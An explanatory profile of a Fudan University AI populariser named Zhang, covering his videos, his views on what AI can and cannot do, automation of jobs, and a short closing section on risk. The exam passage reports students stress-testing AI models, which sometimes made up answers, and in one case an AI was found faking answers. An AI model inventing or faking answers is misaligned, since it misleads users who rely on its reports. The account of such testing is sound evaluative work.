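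The broadcaster was reporting on a court case in Hangzhou in which two people had used AI to animate the faces in other people's photographs and log in to their shopping accounts. Such fraud gives companies a reason to collect more footage, which would make Zhang's warning more relevant.

The video did well in 2021, and Zhang has periodically re-edited and reposted it since. According to the Fudan profile, it was popular every time, and in March 2026 it reached the trending list again. It probably stays popular because viewers learn something surprising about an object they use every day, and can act on it without knowing what a mask is.

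### Zhang's method

Zhang describes his approach as using plain language to cover hot topics, blind spots and misconceptions. The face authentication video, for example, covers a blind spot. He covers hot topics because new developments in AI make people anxious, and he thinks someone should "detoxify" the subject as soon as that happens. He considers whether a point suits video before using it, and he doesn't regard a video as a research paper in simpler words.

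He also looks for material outside the university. He registered as a driver for a ride-hailing service because he was curious about how it used AI. Companies seldom publish their dispatch systems in full, but as a driver he could study how the system assigned trips, chose the order of pickups and balanced efficiency against fairness between drivers. Zhang says this makes his writing about applications more concrete.

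By 2026 this work had led to his role as chair of the Chinese Association of Automation's committee for popularising science. On 23 September he gave a public lecture in Yangpu, with places for 100 people, on whether AI is a friend or a rival. Wenhui Daily (2026), in *小狗会的题AI却不会*, reported him as saying that a language model may fail to work out how to get a ten-metre bamboo pole through a city gate, while a small dog turns the pole and walks through.

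Like Zhou Botong's hands, the dog is easy to remember and needs no technical background. But such examples can go out of date, and a reader can still enjoy the story of the dog years after a new model has solved the puzzle.

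## What Zhang says AI can and cannot do

When Zhang publicly discusses what AI can do, he starts from the idea that its limits move, which is the idea behind the title of *The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2026, he illustrated this for Fudan University's newspaper with computers' wins at draughts, chess and, in 2016, Go.

The three wins came against opponents of different strength. Wenhui Daily reported that in a lecture that September, Zhang identified the draughts program as Arthur Samuel's and dated its win to 1957. Samuel's program beat a human player, whereas the chess and Go programs beat Garry Kasparov and Lee Sedol, two of the strongest players in history. No draughts program won a world title until 1994. If the test is beating the best in the world, the boundary barely moved for almost forty years after Samuel's win, then moved in draughts, chess and Go within just over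 twenty years.

AI's past wins therefore show that it can overcome a limit, but not which limit it will overcome next, or when. "Boundary" is a sensible word for such a limit, because in using it Zhang claims only to describe what AI can and cannot do now.

### Hubert Dreyfus and the trouble with rules

Zhang took the idea that AI has limits from Hubert Dreyfus, who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Dreyfus attacked the assumption, common among AI researchers at the time, that intelligence consists of applying rules to separate facts. If that were true, programmers could create intelligence just by writing down enough rules and facts.

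Dreyfus replied that rules don't fully specify when they apply. A driver who knows the rule "stop at a red light" also knows to go through if a police officer waves the traffic on. A programmer can add that exception, but then the program has to tell a police officer from a pedestrian greeting a friend, and a rule for that will have exceptions too. People don't need an endless list of rules because they already have a sense of what matters in a situation. Dreyfus thought this sense came from having a body, needs and a life among other people, none of which a computer had. He expected programs to do best in closed worlds such as games, where the rules cover everything relevant, and to struggle with ordinary life.

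Zhang titled the section of his book on this "Dreyfus's critique and prophecy", which suggests he credits Dreyfus with some foresight. Fudan's profile doesn't list which predictions he thinks came true. His closest public answer comes from a talk on 12 September 2026, reported by Yicai. Zhang said that the human mind is extremely complex, but that nobody has to describe it with the simple rules people have worked out over thousands of years of civilisation. He said AI can learn more complicated patterns, given enough computing power, data and suitable models.

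Dreyfus would have accepted the first half of that. In a later edition he took neural networks more seriously than rule-based programs, though he doubted they would generalise as people do without human-like bodies and needs. Zhang is more hopeful, and recent language models support his view, since they handle a great deal of everyday context that nobody wrote down for them. But his optimism makes it harder to say what AI can't do, because if a machine can learn patterns that nobody can state, it may also learn skills that people can't explain.

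### ChatGPT in 2023

Zhang's 2023 survey for specialists, "ChatGPT: Potential, prospects, and limitations", covers the chatbot's history, strengths, weaknesses and possible uses. It also covers what ChatGPT meant for trustworthy AI, search engines and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can).

Anyone who used ChatGPT in early 2023 could see that its knowledge stopped in 2021 and that it stated falsehoods as fluently as facts. Current systems can search the web, so the first weakness matters much less. The second, usually called hallucination, has persisted. In July 2026 Su Hao, who heads Fudan's institute for physical intelligence, said in a speech that even the cleverest models cannot avoid it (Su Hao, *物理智能的使命，是把人还给人*).

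### The argument of September 2026

The talk on 12 September is the fullest statement of Zhang's current views. He gave it at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, in Shanghai, at a forum that Fudan's School of Philosophy and Yicai organised. The title asked how humans can coexist with AI. His argument had five parts:

1. AI can do better than people at any learning-related task that people can standardise and turn into a procedure.
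2. Tasks that people find easy remain hard for machines, because evolution had nearly four billion years to develop the abilities behind them.
3. AI's output is essentially statistical, so it cannot express individuality.
4. Standardised office jobs are more exposed to AI than hands-on manual work.
5. People should hold on to critical thinking, a personal character and perspective, and imagination.

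### Standardised tasks

A university exam supports the claim about standardised tasks. *给AI摆摆“鸿门宴”没什么不好* (Beijing Daily's website, 2026) describes a class of 51 students who had to write questions for three AI models. The more the models got wrong, the higher the student's mark. Their teacher had stopped setting ordinary problems because AI answered a standard algorithm question faster and more accurately than any student.

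The class average was 85.7, and four students wrote papers on which one of the models scored zero. Some left out essential information or asked questions with no standard answer, and the models made something up. Others filled the input to its maximum length until the model lost track of the data. One asked an AI to write the questions, noticed that it was faking answers, and added a step to check them. The students were looking for failures, so their marks don't show how often the models fail on ordinary questions. But the models failed where Zhang would expect, on questions that departed from the usual form.

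Mathematics is a harder case for him, because nobody has a procedure for solving famous open problems. Yet djbinder (December 2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Most of the wave's results were not simply counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying one case after another. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, jointly warned about the rapid use of AI on mathematical problems. According to People's Daily (2026), in *别被“遇事不决问AI”困住*, they feared that the aims of AI development and of mathematics could become seriously misaligned, with too little time left to check results, draw out methods and credit earlier work.

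Zhang could reply that checking a proof is standardised, even though finding one isn't. A computer can check whether each step follows, so a system can make millions of attempts and learn from those that pass. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim, because AI would then have the advantage wherever people can define success clearly, which includes far more than routine work.

Paid freelance projects have no such automatic test. In the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, AI agents attempt real projects and are scored on how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. AI still fell short on most of the projects, so Zhang is right that work is harder to automate when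 the client's wishes are vague and every job is different. But scores rose so much in thirteen months that this difficulty is a poor basis for planning a career.

Zhang seems to know this. In his other September lecture, he said research software was moving from completing lines of code towards a "fully automated research intern", leaving people to state what they want and check that they got it. Such an intern would need to do more than follow standard procedures.

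### Moravec's paradox

Zhang's contrast between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. His explanation was also evolutionary. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving for so long that people don't notice the effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it rather badly.

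Zhang's four billion years is roughly the age of life on Earth, but nervous systems have existed for only several hundred million of those years, which would be a fairer figure. More importantly, the time an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how long engineers will need to reproduce it. Recognising objects by sight was a standard example of the paradox, yet neural networks learned to do it well within a few years once they had enough labelled pictures. Zhang's own gait research has benefited from the same change.

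A shortage of data may better explain what remains hard. The internet holds an enormous amount of text, but very little on how hard to grip a wet glass. Su Hao made a similar point in July, when he said that language is only a projection of the world, so a model can describe a cup breaking on the floor without ever having felt a cup's weight. But he called himself a firm optimist about physical intelligence, because he thinks machines can get that experience by acting in the world and finding out when they are wrong. If this explanation is right, the gap between thinking and handling things should shrink as robots collect experience.

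Progress in robotics has been uneven. *Global Times* (环球时报) reported that one robot at an AI conference in Suzhou assembled toy blocks, while another put phone circuit boards into a testing machine and passed on those that worked. Robots already test components widely in industry. Staff at the stand said threading needles and folding clothes were jobs for the future, although the American company Physical Intelligence had shown a robot folding laundry in 2024. Folding shirts in a demonstration is still easier than tidying a stranger's bedroom, so Zhang's claim is reasonable as a description of the present, but evolution gives no reason to expect it to stay true.

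### Does "statistical" mean "without individuality"?

Zhang is right that a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, chooses one of those pieces, and repeats the process. He concludes that the output cannot reflect individuality, so what he calls *huoren gan*, the sense that a living person is behind something, will become more valuable.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the probabilities depend on the text the model is given. A model might assign "Kind regards" a probability of 60 percent as the end of an email and "Cheerio" 1 percent. If it is then given twenty emails from someone who always signs off with "Cheerio", the probability of "Cheerio" might rise above 90 percent. The method is still statistical, but the result now reflects one person's habits.

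GaitSet, from Zhang's own group, is an even better counterexample. It learns from the walks of many people to find what distinguishes each person's walk. Statistics can measure individual differences very precisely, as well as average them away.

The *People's Daily* commentary describes nearly the opposite problem. It warns students that the more narrowly they instruct an AI, the more closely its answers will fit what they already think, until they mistake their own views for a view of the world. If that is right, AI can reflect an individual too closely.

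Zhang's best reply would be that reflecting a person is different from being one. The model that writes "Cheerio" is reproducing a habit somebody acquired over a lifetime, and will stop as soon as the next user arrives. It has no past of its own to write from and nothing to lose by being wrong. He could also make the practical point that if a million people give the same model the same short request, the results will probably resemble one another more than a million pieces written without help, so a writer with something particular to say will stand out.

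Both replies are fairly strong, but neither depends on the output being statistical, since the first is about who is speaking and the second is about how people use the tool. Zhang would do better to make those arguments directly, because a reader who has seen a model imitate a friend's emails will not believe that it can't do style.

### Office work and manual work

In his second September lecture, Zhang based the claim about jobs on Anthropic's forecast of how far AI could replace different kinds of work. Anthropic sells AI models, mostly for office use, so it knows a lot about the subject but also has a financial stake in it. The forecast covers tasks that AI could take over and does not count jobs lost.

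*AI 变革背景下的中国教育现代化*, a report on Chinese education and AI by ShanghaiTech University (2026), reached a similar view. It found that the degree subjects demanding the highest entrance scores were the easiest for AI to replace, because they rely heavily on rules. Craftspeople were in a better position if their work involved emotional value or complex hand-eye coordination. But the report also refers to AI replacing low-skilled jobs, and treats rural children's weaker schooling as a danger for that reason, so working outside an office isn't much protection by itself.

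The employment figures are mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This fits Zhang's claim, at least for people starting out. However, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

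Zhang's first premise is a better guide to which jobs are exposed to AI than the distinction between blue-collar and white-collar work. If standardisation exposes a job to AI, it should do so in factories as well as offices. Testing circuit boards is manual work, but a robot can do it because every board is the same shape and arrives in the same place. A plumber in an old building meets a different arrangement of pipes every day. Office work varies in the same way, from a clerk copying figures between forms to a manager calming an angry client.

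Zhang also expects new occupations, such as the "AI interpreter" (AI解读师) he mentioned in both talks. Neither press report includes a description of the job or an estimate of how many there might be, so the example doesn't help much in judging whether new jobs will make up for lost ones.

### What people should keep

Among the abilities Zhang wants people to keep, the strongest argument is for critical thinking. The students who beat the AI models did so partly by noticing invented answers. Even if models become much more reliable, users will still have to decide when to trust them, and those who can't judge an answer can only guess whether to trust it.

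Much of this was common advice in Chinese universities that autumn. Fudan's president, Jin Li, passed on a student's suggestion to practise asking good questions, judging AI's answers and taking responsibility for decisions. The advice was relevant to Fudan's new students. Nearly all of those who answered a university survey had used AI tools, and almost eight in ten used them habitually. Responsibility is a useful addition to Zhang's list because people don't have to be better than machines to bear it. For example, a doctor is still responsible for a treatment even if the software that recommended it is better at diagnosis.

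Imagination is the weakest item on the list, as Zhang's own favourite example shows. Zhang told the audience that when AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, professionals immediately dismissed it as bad. The move turned out to be brilliant, and nothing like it appeared in the records of human games. At the Yicai forum, he cited AlphaGo's unfamiliar moves as a sign that AI could depart from traditional human thinking and learn from zero. However, the version that beat Lee had begun by studying human games. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them in 2017. Still, if a program can find a move that the best players had never considered, people can't count on machines to lack imagination, though imagination may still be worth cultivating for its own sake.

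Zhang advises people to become "hexagonal warriors", Chinese slang for all-rounders that comes from charts plotting six abilities as the corners of a hexagon. He told Fudan's newspaper that nobody can predict which industry AI will hit first, so relying on a single one is too risky. As with spreading savings over several investments, learning several skills gives less protection if they can all lose value at once. AI could undercut programming, translation and copywriting at the same time, for example. Zhang's own skills are more varied, as he is also a certified swimming and snowboarding instructor. A second profession would be harder to acquire for a junior accountant with two children than for him.

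### Risk, control and regulation

Zhang has said very little in public about the larger dangers of AI. The accounts of his two September talks contain nothing about people losing control of AI systems, safety testing or regulation. His clearest warning of harm, the video about face authentication in the shower, is about privacy. He sounded optimistic in the Fudan profile, where he explained the exclamation mark after "unlimited future" on his book's cover as a sign of how much remains to explore in the coexistence of people and machines.

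One of Zhang's books is called "Will AI surpass humans?", but his answer is not clear from the title. Another Chinese academic, Wang Jin of Soochow University, told *Global Times* that AI might surpass individual people in particular fields by the end of 2026, but could not soon match humanity's collective intelligence, which includes culture, values and emotion. No comparable statement by Zhang has been found.

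The computer scientist Guojie Li (2026) also writes about AI's boundaries in *Where are the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence?*, but he asks what people should prevent AI from doing, while Zhang describes what it is able to do. Li argues that people should stop talking about machines as if they had consciousness or values. In Li's view, the real danger is "unconscious intelligence" that keeps changing the real world with no constraint from human civilisation and no kill switch. Li's question becomes more pressing as AI becomes able to do more, but there is no public record of how Zhang would answer it.
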